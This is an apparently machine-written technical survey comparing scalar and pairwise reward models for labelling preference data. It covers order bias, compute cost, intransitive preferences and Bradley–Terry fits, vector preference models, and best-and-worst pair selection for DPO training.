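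Jiang and colleagues' results on short texts fit this explanation. They picked the best of several outputs using PairRanker and SummaReranker, an older model that scores each candidate separately. On news summaries averaging 70 words, SummaReranker improved quality, measured by overlap with reference texts, by 5.8% and PairRanker by 6.4%. On translations averaging 31 words, the gains were 0.6% and 6.1%. On sentences of about 13 words, SummaReranker made the result 1.2% worse, while PairRanker improved it by 2.5%. They suspect that shorter candidates resemble each other more, which makes separate scores less informative. The three tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not be the only reason.

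### The order of the answers matters

A pairwise model processes one response before the other, and its preference can change if their order is swapped. Dong and colleagues' design is inherently asymmetric because tokens in Llama cannot attend to later tokens. The tokens of response B can therefore attend to response A, but not the reverse.

Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the candidates when training PairRanker, which then gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time. Judges that write out their reasoning can be much less stable. Whitehouse and colleagues tested an untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model on JudgeBench, and it was right on 67% of pairs in one order and 42% in the other. On PPE Correctness, a set of answers to questions with checkable solutions, its verdict changed with the order on 44% of pairs. Training on both orders reduced this to 37%, and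 giving a reward only for being right in both orders reduced it to 29%.

The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. If a model gives a response a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. If it gives 0.7 to whichever response comes first, each averages 0.5, which correctly shows that the model has no information about the pair. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, accept a preference only if both orders agree and otherwise record a tie. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generated driving scenes, removes the problem by design, comparing images with a formula whose output changes sign but not size when the images swap places. None of these remedies rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

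Whitehouse and colleagues trained pairwise and single-response judges on the same 22,000 pairs. Swapping the order of two responses can change a pairwise judge's verdict but not a single-response judge's, though the latter can give both responses the same score. When both order-dependent verdicts and ties were counted as errors, the 8-billion-parameter single-response judge got 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs right and the best pairwise judge 43.9%. At 70 billion parameters, the figures were 65.0% and 61.2%.

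This overstates the difference, because a developer can settle undecided pairs with a coin toss. The 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge then gets about 72.6% of pairs right, which is the average of its accuracy in the two orders, and the single-response judge gets 71.9%. On JudgeBench, the pairwise judge leads by about two points at this size, but the single-response judge leads by about four at the smaller size. A developer could instead discard undecided pairs. On PPE Correctness, the 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge would then be right on 78% of the remaining pairs, compared with 75% for the single-response judge, but the developer would lose 22% of the data instead of 14%.

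### How many comparisons sixteen responses need

The table assumes a prompt of 100 tokens and 16 responses of 400 tokens each.

| Procedure | Passes | Tokens read | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar scoring | 16 | 8,000 | A score for every response |
| Every pair, one order | 120 | 108,000 | A full ranking |
| Every pair, both orders | 240 | 216,000 | A full ranking, less affected by order |
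| Knockout, one order | 15 | 13,500 | The best response |
| Two knockouts, one order | 22 | 19,800 | The best and the worst response |
| Comparison with one fixed response, one order | 15 | 13,500 | A value for every response, relative to the fixed one |

A knockout among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons because each comparison eliminates one response until only the best remains. Finding the worst response as well takes only seven more. The first round has eight comparisons, finding the best of the eight winners takes seven, and finding the worst of the eight losers takes another seven.

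In a knockout, a single error can eliminate the best response. If every comparison were right 75% of the time and the errors were independent, the best of 16 responses would survive all four rounds only 32% of the time. This estimate is too low, since some of its opponents would be easy to beat, but it shows why developers might run more comparisons. PairRanker's lower-compute procedure goes through the responses in random order and keeps the winner so far. Like the knockout, it takes 15 comparisons, each in both orders, for a total of 30 passes.

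In reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues compare every response with one chosen at random from the same group. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, objects that limiting comparisons in this way makes a response's reward depend on which others it happens to be compared with. For example, a good response and an excellent one may both beat a weak one so clearly that they get the same reward.

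Pairwise comparison takes even more compute if the model writes out its reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise judges wrote about 500 tokens per judgement, so comparing all 120 pairs once would produce about 60,000 tokens for one prompt. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that some recent judges also sample several chains of reasoning per comparison, and describes this as too slow and expensive for ranking large groups.

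### From comparisons to a ranking

The simplest way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking is to count each response's wins. Jiang and colleagues also tried adding up the confidence values, counting losses as negative, and the two methods can disagree. Suppose response A beats B and C with a confidence of 0.2 each, and B beats C with a confidence of 3. A ranks first by wins, with two to B's one, but B ranks first by total confidence, with 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 to A's 0.4.

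Jiang and colleagues preferred adding up confidence, although the differences in their results are small. On news summaries, adding up confidence scored 47.39 on the ROUGE-1 overlap measure, while counting wins and the procedure with fewer passes both scored 47.29. The procedure with fewer passes was slightly ahead on short sentences written by a T5 model. If only the top response matters, most of the 240 passes seem to add little.

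A third option is to fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results, as with chess ratings. This again gives every response a single number, and it doesn't require comparing every pair. But the numbers apply only within that group, and adding a seventeenth response would require new comparisons.

### Does reading both responses improve accuracy?

To compare scalar and pairwise reward models, an experiment should keep the starting model and training data the same and change only the model's input. Dong and colleagues come close, training both of their reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mixture of public preference data. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) started both kinds from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained them on human-annotated data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) compares two models of the same size on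 summaries, and *ReinDriveGen* compares two that share a frozen image network.

| Source | Test | Scored separately | Read together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | RewardBench, chat | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Dong and colleagues | RewardBench, difficult chat | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| Dong and colleagues | RewardBench, safety | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Dong and colleagues | RewardBench, reasoning | 86.4 | 94.7 |
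| Ye and colleagues | Text creation | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Ye and colleagues | Mathematics | 84.8 | 84.6 |
| Ye and colleagues | Code | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | Summaries | about 76 | about 78 |
| *ReinDriveGen* | Images of vehicles | 91 | 95 |

The eight-point gain on reasoning, which in this benchmark means mathematics and code, is the best-known argument for pairwise models. But the two models also differed in learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁶ for the scalar model, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the pairwise one) and batch size. The pairwise model kept the language model's own output layer, while the scalar model had a new one.

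Ye and colleagues' experiment is better controlled in this respect, because both of their models output a number through a new layer. They found no significant difference, even on mathematics and code, and say they could not reproduce the benefit Jiang and colleagues reported. Much of Dong and colleagues' gain may have come from keeping the original output layer rather than from reading both answers, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The other two experiments suggest a benefit of two to four points, though one is about images.

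### Does written reasoning improve it?

Ye and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model as a judge that reads both answers and writes out its reasons. It scored 72.4 on text creation, three points above the pairwise model without reasoning. Its scores of 85.0 on mathematics and 70.1 on code were hardly better than that model's. This is surprising, since written reasoning should help most where an answer can be checked step by step.

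Results from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, instead favour the scalar model. In Whitehouse and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter scalar model scored 67.5 on the full PPE benchmark, while its generative model of the same size scored 62.2. Using 32 votes filtered by another model raised the generative model's score only to 65.2.

More recent judges do better. Jia and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge without training it for the task. For each pair, it lists how the answers differ, writes criteria that fit those differences and compares the answers on each criterion. The judge scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1 for Skywork's best scalar model. When it scored each answer separately, its average over four benchmarks fell from 89.4 to 86.1. Jia and colleagues had tuned the judge's guidelines by testing them on preference pairs, which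 may favour the pairwise version. Still, a policy trained with the pairwise version as its reward averaged 71.3 over five benchmarks, against 69.4 with separate scoring and 68.4 with a scalar reward model.

Part of this lead comes from the judge's size. A smaller judge, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, has the same base as Skywork's scalar model. It scored 10 points higher than Skywork's model on RM-Bench and 16 points higher on JudgeBench, but about three points lower on both RewardBench 2 and a set of Chinese human preferences. The judge had no training for the task, whereas Skywork trained its model on 26 million preference pairs.

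Comparison can also look better than it is when the separate scores are badly spread. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) finds that language models agree better with human reviewers when they compare papers than when they rate them. The advantage disappears after recalibration, so the ratings had ordered the papers about as well but put them at the wrong places on the scale. A labeller that only needs the order of responses to one prompt would gain nothing from such an improvement.

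### Scoring many responses in one pass

A reward model can also read all the candidates at once and still give each a score. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a model for questions about images and videos. They join the prompt and all the responses into one text with separators. The model then turns the vector of each response's last token into a score, much as a scalar model does. Training raises the score of the best response relative to the others. With two responses, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss.

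With Molmo2, a 4-billion-parameter model, joint scoring averaged 64.8 over six benchmarks and separate scoring averaged 54.0, using the same training data. With a Qwen model of the same size, the averages were 65.1 and 63.0, but separate scoring scored higher on all three image benchmarks that consist of pairs. The advantage therefore depends a good deal on the starting model. Joint scoring of four responses was up to 3.9 times faster, mainly on videos, because the network had to process the video only once. Yang and colleagues measured speed with up to 16 responses but accuracy with no more than four.

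The order of the responses matters here too, because these models attend only to earlier text. The first response is scored without any influence from the others, while the last response's score can depend on all of them. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses in training to limit this. A third response may also affect how two others compare. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked Llama 3 models to rank three responses and then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the replacement's position. These were general-purpose models following instructions, and training may reduce the effect.

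### Does comparison make surface features count for more?

When two answers are side by side, a difference in tone may be easier to see than a difference in correctness. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether this misleads judges. Four open language models judged pairs of answers, and another model then rewrote each losing answer to be more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewriting changed the preference in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

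When two answers followed the instructions equally well, their separate marks were identical 85% to 93% of the time, whereas the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. This may be partly because a seven-point scale is too coarse to register small differences of any kind, but coarseness alone would not explain the results of another test, in which one answer broke some of its formatting instructions and had an assertive tone. Separate marks still identified the better answer about as often as before, while direct comparison became much less accurate.

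Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *The Comparative Trap* that which method works better depends on the pairs being judged. On ordinary answers, direct comparison agreed with people more often than separate marking did, by 5 to 17 points across four OpenAI models. On pairs designed to mislead, where the worse answer looks better but doesn't follow the instruction, separate marking did better, by 16 points for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4o mini, 5 for GPT-4 and 2 for GPT-4o, so the gap seems to shrink as judges improve.

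Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the answer it then chose. To fix this, they have the judge assess each answer separately, then compare the two with both assessments in view. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68% to 78% on the misleading pairs but lowered it from 67% to 64% on ordinary ones.

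Results from Jia and colleagues' judge suggest that direct comparison need not have this weakness. The judge scored 93.0 when comparing pairs and 91.1 when scoring answers separately on RM-Bench, which includes elaborately styled wrong answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that four of five judges chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators on 30 pairs. This is evidence of a bias towards formatting, but there was no test of separate scoring to show whether comparison made the bias worse.

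These results are limited evidence about scalar reward models, because Tripathi et al. and Jeong et al. mostly tested general-purpose models prompted to score answers. A scalar reward model reads one answer at a time, but it can still learn from its training pairs to favour longer or more confident answers.

### Choosing a design for labelling

Scalar models are the practical choice when there are many candidates. Dong and colleagues labelled data with their scalar model, even though their pairwise model was better at reasoning, because it needed less computation and they judged it good enough on other tasks. They also wanted to counter a bias towards long answers, which is easy to do by subtracting a length penalty from the score.

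Pairwise models make more sense when there are only two responses per prompt, as in Mistral's training procedure, because one comparison then determines the label, or two if the developers check both orders. They also make more sense for mathematics and code, where one line can decide which answer is right, although Ye and colleagues' results are a reason to test this on the data at hand before adopting a pairwise model.

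Developers can also combine the two. A scalar model could score 16 responses and send the top four to a pairwise model, which would need 12 more passes to compare every pair in both orders. This would help rank top responses with similar scores, but it could not recover a good response that the scalar model had ranked fifth or lower.

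## Preferences that no single score can represent

A pairwise reward model can produce a cycle, in which it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. A scalar reward model can't produce a cycle, because its scores always have an order. This is convenient for labelling, but several papers on reward modelling treat it as a defect, because people's preferences may contain cycles.

### What one number per response implies

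Preferences are *transitive* if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C. Annotators disagree with each other, so statisticians state the condition in probabilities. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least 0.5. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) list three versions of the condition:

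- weak stochastic transitivity, where $p_{AC}$ is at least 0.5
- moderate stochastic transitivity, where $p_{AC}$ is at least the smaller of $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$
- strong stochastic transitivity, where $p_{AC}$ is at least the larger of the two.

A scalar model always satisfies the strong version, and therefore all three. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then

$$
r_A - r_C = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) \ge \max(r_A - r_B,\; r_B - r_C)
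$$

because neither gap is negative. Any rule that turns larger gaps into larger probabilities then makes $p_{AC}$ at least as large as the other two, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a different curve doesn't help.

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter still. If annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, the score gaps are 0.85 and 1.39, so the model must predict that they prefer A to C 90% of the time. If the real figure is 75%, the ranking A, B, C is still sensible, but no scalar model can match all three probabilities.

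### The three-way cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. To match this, $r_A - r_B$, $r_B - r_C$ and $r_C - r_A$ would each have to be 2.2, but they always add up to zero.

| Model | A over B | B over C | C over A | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct probabilities | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Equal scores | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Scores of 2, 1 and 0 | 73% | 73% | 12% | 0.92 |

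When people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, a Bradley–Terry model fits best by giving all three responses the same score. The comparisons with B then pull A's score up exactly as hard as the comparisons with C pull it down, and the scores of B and C are balanced in the same way. The loss is convex in the scores, so no other solution is better. Ranking the responses A, B, C gets two of the three pairs right, but the model is then confidently wrong about the third, which raises the loss by more than the two correct pairs lower it.

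Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores that best fit the data, weighting each pair by how often it is compared. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the developers chose. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time, but compare the first two pairs ten times as often as the third, the best-fitting scores put A about 1.5 above B and B about 1.5 above C. The model then predicts that annotators prefer A to C 95% of the time, when they prefer C 90% of the time.

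Eight responses to a prompt have 28 pairwise probabilities, which a scalar reward model must derive from only seven independent differences between scores. For 16 responses, the numbers are 120 and 15. Fang and colleagues note that the model therefore needs fewer numbers but can represent fewer patterns of preference. Needing fewer numbers is useful because few datasets contain enough votes to estimate 28 separate probabilities for one prompt.

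*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a ranking part, which scores can express, and a cyclic part, which they can't. In the 90% cycle, the ranking part is zero. But a cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. Suppose the ranking part puts A, B and C one unit apart, and the cyclic part adds 1 to the gaps between neighbours and subtracts 1 from the gap between A and C. The gaps become 2, 2 and 1, which give preference probabilities of 88%, 88% and 73%. A scalar model can't match all three probabilities, but the order is still A, B, C.

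### How consistent people produce a cycle

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785, and it is now usually named after him.

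When many annotators are divided equally among these three rankings, a scalar model again gives equal scores and has a loss of 0.69. The lowest loss any model could reach is 0.64, so a cycle of this strength would be hard to see in a training curve.

A single judge can also have cyclic preferences. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, describes a judge that prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities. If the rankings of the responses on those qualities match Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rankings, the judge's preferences form the same cycle.

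Preferences can form a cycle even if each response has a fixed average quality. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that scores plus random noise give transitive preferences if the noise has the same distribution for every response. Its counterexample for unequal noise is Efron's dice, a set of four in which each die beats the next, and the last beats the first, two-thirds of the time. One die has a 3 on every face and beats another that has two 6s and four 2s. The die with all 3s is a bit like a safe answer, and the one it beats is a bit like an answer that a third of readers love and the rest find poor.

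### What a scalar model learns from mixed annotators

A scalar model can misrepresent annotators with different aims even when their combined preferences form no cycle. Suppose response A is one sentence, B is a paragraph and C is a page. 60% of the annotators want brevity and rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% want an explanation but dislike padding, so they rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and everyone prefers B to C.

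If the data compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. This happens because, with equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores always rank options by average win rate, which is 70% for B and 60% for A. Whether B is the wrong choice is debatable, since every annotator ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But a developer who wants to know whether most people prefer A or B would get the wrong label.

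*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a milder case from real data, in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs. Their majority preferences contain no cycle, and St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 votes to 134. The scores fitted with Thurstone's model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry, still put Barcelona slightly ahead, at 0.333 to 0.325, because Barcelona did better than St. Gallen against Milan and Stockholm. That difference is far smaller than the statistical error, so neither order is certain.

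A 60% majority could come from two camps with firm opinions or from annotators who all lean slightly the same way, and one vote per person isn't enough to tell which. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the groups in a mixed population, but rankings of three or more responses can.

### The argument against scalar models

The argument that scalar reward models are inadequate labellers needs four premises:

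1. Human preferences among responses contain cycles that are more than noise.
2. These cycles are common enough to matter.
3. A scalar reward model cannot represent them.
4. A labeller has to represent them to choose good pairs.

Scalar models can't represent cyclic preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The other claims in this section depend on evidence, most of which isn't about people judging responses to a prompt.

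### Are the cycles real?

Noise alone produces many cycles. If an annotator can't tell three responses apart and guesses on each pair, two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, a rate of 25%. Even if the responses have a true order and each vote follows it 75% of the time, about 19% of triples will form a cycle. Cycles in a dataset with one vote per pair are therefore weak evidence that the underlying preferences are cyclic.

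Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how common cyclic choices are. Singh and Davidov cite reports of such choices going back to Amos Tversky's work in 1969, and papers from 1985 and 1992 that question how often they occur.

Chawla and colleagues have the best evidence that noise is not the whole explanation, though it mostly concerns language models. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives, and dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The models judged each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. The researchers then measured how far the results violated strong stochastic transitivity:

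$$
\max\big(\max(p_{AB}, p_{BC}) - p_{AC},\; 0\big)
$$

averaged over triples with A ranked above B and B above C. In nearly all cases, the average was larger than a single set of scores with random noise could explain, and the violations remained after the researchers fixed the wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

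Some preferences that no single score can represent are mistakes. City populations have a true order, but a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model sometimes treated Denver as nearly as large as New York and sometimes as one of the smaller cities on the list. A reward model that represented such preferences faithfully would reproduce the inconsistency, while one limited to a single order might average out some of it.

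Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the Moral Machine. They attributed 59% of comparisons to a set of preferences that protects children and pregnant women, and 26% to another that protects doctors and executives. The remaining 15% fitted neither. This supports the idea that a crowd mixes several rankings, but it doesn't show that the majority's preferences form a cycle. If 59% of people always followed the same ranking, they would win every majority vote and no cycle could occur.

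### How common are cycles among responses?

In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which concerns long answers to questions, AI judges' preferences formed a cycle 4.7% of the time for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. All three rates are below the 19% that a noisy judge with perfectly transitive preferences could produce. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that violations of transitivity generally become more frequent as the compared models get closer in quality, and that GPT-3.5-Turbo produces more of them than GPT-4-Turbo. One would expect both findings if many of the violations were noise.

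*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. It reports that GPT-4 beat every other model in its selection, even though the votes violated stronger forms of transitivity. But these results are averages over many prompts, which could hide cycles in preferences on individual prompts.

Two higher counts come from procedures designed to find or build cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures as voters on which language model was better. It searched every combination of three out of six measures, including running time and output size, and found a cycle in at least one combination for 51 of 57 subjects. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For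 example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. No annotator made these three choices when asked which response was better overall. Even with this method, the four datasets have only 216 to 363 instances each, from a source with 64,000 prompts.

The frequency of real cycles in preference data is unknown because no one has collected a large set of repeated human votes on all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. Datasets labelled by a scalar reward model can't help, since its scores never produce a cycle within a prompt.

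### Does choosing one best response avoid the problem?

A scalar reward model can often label preference data correctly even when no single score can represent all the preferences, because a labeller only needs to identify a good response and a worse one and doesn't have to get every probability right. Suppose A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, but D beats all three and E loses to all three. A scalar model can score D highest and E lowest, so pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses would give a correct label despite the cycle.

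*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Bradley–Terry training doesn't necessarily produce those scores, however. In the example with the one-sentence answer, A beat every other response but got only the second-highest score.

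When the top responses form a cycle, none is best, because most annotators would prefer another response to whichever one the labeller chooses. A pairwise model could reveal the cycle, but the developer would still have to choose a response arbitrarily, record a tie or drop the prompt. A scalar model would give the responses similar scores, so a rule that discards pairs with small margins would drop these pairs too.

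If the policy happens to produce only A and B, the scalar model is a worse labeller than a pairwise model. In the 90% cycle, nine in ten annotators prefer A to B, so a pairwise model could label the pair with confidence. The scalar model gives A and B equal scores, so its label is no better than chance.

Reinforcement learning can also handle cyclic preferences by training a policy to vary its answers. If the policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, no single response beats it more than half the time. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train policies towards mixtures of this kind. A single preference pair can't represent such a mixture, because it has only one chosen response.

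### Vectors instead of one number

Zhang and colleagues' *general preference model* gives each response a short list of numbers. With two numbers per response, $a$ and $b$, the model computes

$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2)
$$

Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the expression in brackets, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the expression becomes $a_1 - a_2$ and the model is an ordinary scalar reward model.

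The model can represent the 90% cycle by placing the responses evenly around a circle, with A at (1.59, 0), B at (−0.80, 1.38) and C at (−0.80, −1.38). The formula then gives about 2.2 for A against B, B against C and C against A, which corresponds to a 90% preference each time. In practice the model uses up to eight numbers per response and scales the result by an amount that depends on the prompt. Like a scalar model, it reads each response separately, so it takes little compute to run on many responses but can't compare two of them line by line.

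On the preference cycles that Zhang and colleagues constructed, their model was right 100% of the time, while a Bradley–Terry model was right between 50% and 63% of the time. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so the better Bradley–Terry results are close to the limit of 67%.

Two numbers per response are not enough if another response, D, beats everything in the cycle. On the circle, a response beats only those in the half ahead of it, and a cycle goes all the way round. Huang and colleagues prove that longer vectors can handle some such cases but that, at any fixed length, some cycles leave no room for a response that beats them all. They therefore add an ordinary score to the vector part:

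$$
P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big((r_1 - r_2) + (a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2)\big)
$$

A high enough $r$ lets D win against the whole cycle. The table gives the best result for each design on ordinary benchmarks.

| Starting model | Test | Scalar | Vector | Score plus vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 2B | RewardBench | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | RewardBench | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| Gemma, 2B | RewardBench 2 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
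| Llama 3.1, 8B | RewardBench 2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

The RewardBench results come from Zhang and colleagues and the RewardBench 2 results from Huang and colleagues. The small model's seven-point gain probably has little to do with cycles, because these tests mostly measure whether a model can tell better answers from worse ones, which a single score can represent. The gain shrinks to half a point or nothing on the newer test. The hybrid's advantage of about one point is also unreliable, because when Huang and colleagues removed individual components from their larger Llama version, its average sometimes rose by more than half a point.

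Models that can represent cycles also have a theoretical drawback. Makhijani and Ugander prove that, within a broad class, no such model has a concave log-likelihood, the property that would rule out false optima. This matters less for reward models than in classical statistics, because reward models are neural networks and their training has no such guarantee anyway.

Vector reward models don't clearly produce better policies either. After three rounds of training with Zhang and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the vector version had a higher plain win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than the one trained with the scalar version (45.6% against 42.1%), but a lower length-controlled win rate (36.1% against 40.0%). Its answers were also 17% longer. The researchers suggest that vectors may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but a stronger bias towards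 length would produce the same results.

Huang and colleagues report a better result with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. Their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for a scalar reward model of the same size. But they also changed the training schedule, giving the ranking part extra weight early on, so the vectors may account for only some of the gain.

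## How scores become preference labels

Most labelling pipelines avoid cyclic preferences by keeping only two of the scored responses to each prompt and recording which scored higher.

### One prompt, eight answers and one label

Developers begin with a collection of prompts, often from public datasets, and sample several responses to each from the policy. Suppose a parent asks why the sky is blue and wants an answer for a six-year-old. The policy writes eight answers, and a scalar reward model scores them. (These answers and scores are invented.)

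| Answer | Description | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Short, correct and easy to follow | 3.1 |
| B | Much like A, in other words | 2.9 |
| C | Correct but rather long | 2.2 |
| D | Correct, but uses "wavelength" without explaining it | 1.6 |
| E | Correct, but written for adults | 1.5 |
| F | Blames the reflection of the sea | 0.9 |
| G | Mostly about sunsets | 0.4 |
| H | Starts well, then repeats one sentence to the end | −2.6 |

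Best-and-worst selection makes A the chosen response and H the rejected one, with a margin of 5.7. The other six responses usually go unused. If all eight had the same score, the developers would drop the prompt, because the scores would give no reason to prefer one response over another. Some pipelines also drop pairs with small margins.

Eight answers form 28 possible pairs. If the scores are right, the pair with the widest score margin, A and H, makes the most reliable label. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 99.7% chance that people prefer A to H, but only a 55% chance that they prefer A to B.

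After doing this for thousands of prompts, the developers train the policy on the pairs with DPO. The new policy answers another batch of prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and the cycle repeats.

### What the label leaves out

If the best answer to another prompt scores 1.3 and the worst 1.1, these two also become a chosen and a rejected response, and DPO treats the pair exactly as it treats A and H. In *OPTune*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that this wastes information because pairs with wider gaps are more informative. They multiply each pair's loss by $\sigma(\beta_2 \times \text{margin})$, where $\beta_2$ is a positive constant. The margin is never negative, so this weight stays between 0.5 and 1, and a near tie still counts at least half as much as a clear win.

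*Ministral 3* describes a stronger correction. Its pairwise reward model gives a probability $p$ that one response is better, and the loss covers both possible orders. In its simplest form,

$$
\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(z) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-z), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \sigma(z) - p
$$

$z$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and it measures how far the policy has moved towards one response and away from the other. Training pushes $z$ only until $\sigma(z)$ equals $p$, which for the near tie, with $p$ at 0.55, happens when $z$ is about 0.2. An ordinary label sets $p$ to 1, which $\sigma(z)$ never reaches, so training keeps pushing $z$ higher. The table shows how strongly each loss acts on the two pairs at the start of training, when $z$ is zero, with $\beta_2$ set to 1.

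| Loss | Margin of 0.2 | Margin of 5.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by margin | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Probability as label | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A scalar reward model can also supply the preference probability $p$ through the Bradley–Terry formula, but only if the gaps between its scores are calibrated. Mistral's developers calibrated their reward model's probabilities before using them.

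The pair also leaves out answers B to G. Anyone who later wants to choose a different pair or raise the minimum margin will need the original responses and scores, which is a good reason to publish them with the dataset.

### Three rounds of labelling in 2024

Dong and colleagues published a complete version of this loop that others could copy, including the data, code and models. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on public instruction data to get a starting policy. They then used 60,000 prompts from six public collections in three rounds of 20,000.

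In each round, the current policy answered every prompt several times, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7, which makes the choice of tokens less random. The paper gives both 8 and 16 as the number of responses per prompt. The scalar reward model ranked the responses, and the best and worst became a pair unless they were identical. The policy was then trained with DPO for two passes over the data, with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each round continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time compared with starting again. The reference model in the loss was always the starting policy.

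They labelled with their scalar model because it took less compute to run than the pairwise one and made it easy to penalise length. Early runs had shown a significant bias towards long answers.

To measure the bias toward longer responses, they had the starting policy answer 2,000 prompts several times each and correlated the scores with the lengths. The average correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.19 for an older reward model, UltraRM-13B. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses magnifies the effect of even this small correlation. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the higher-scored of two random responses is longer by 0.07 standard deviations on average, while the best of 16 is longer than the worst by 0.21. The final policy did write much longer answers than the starting one.

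| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
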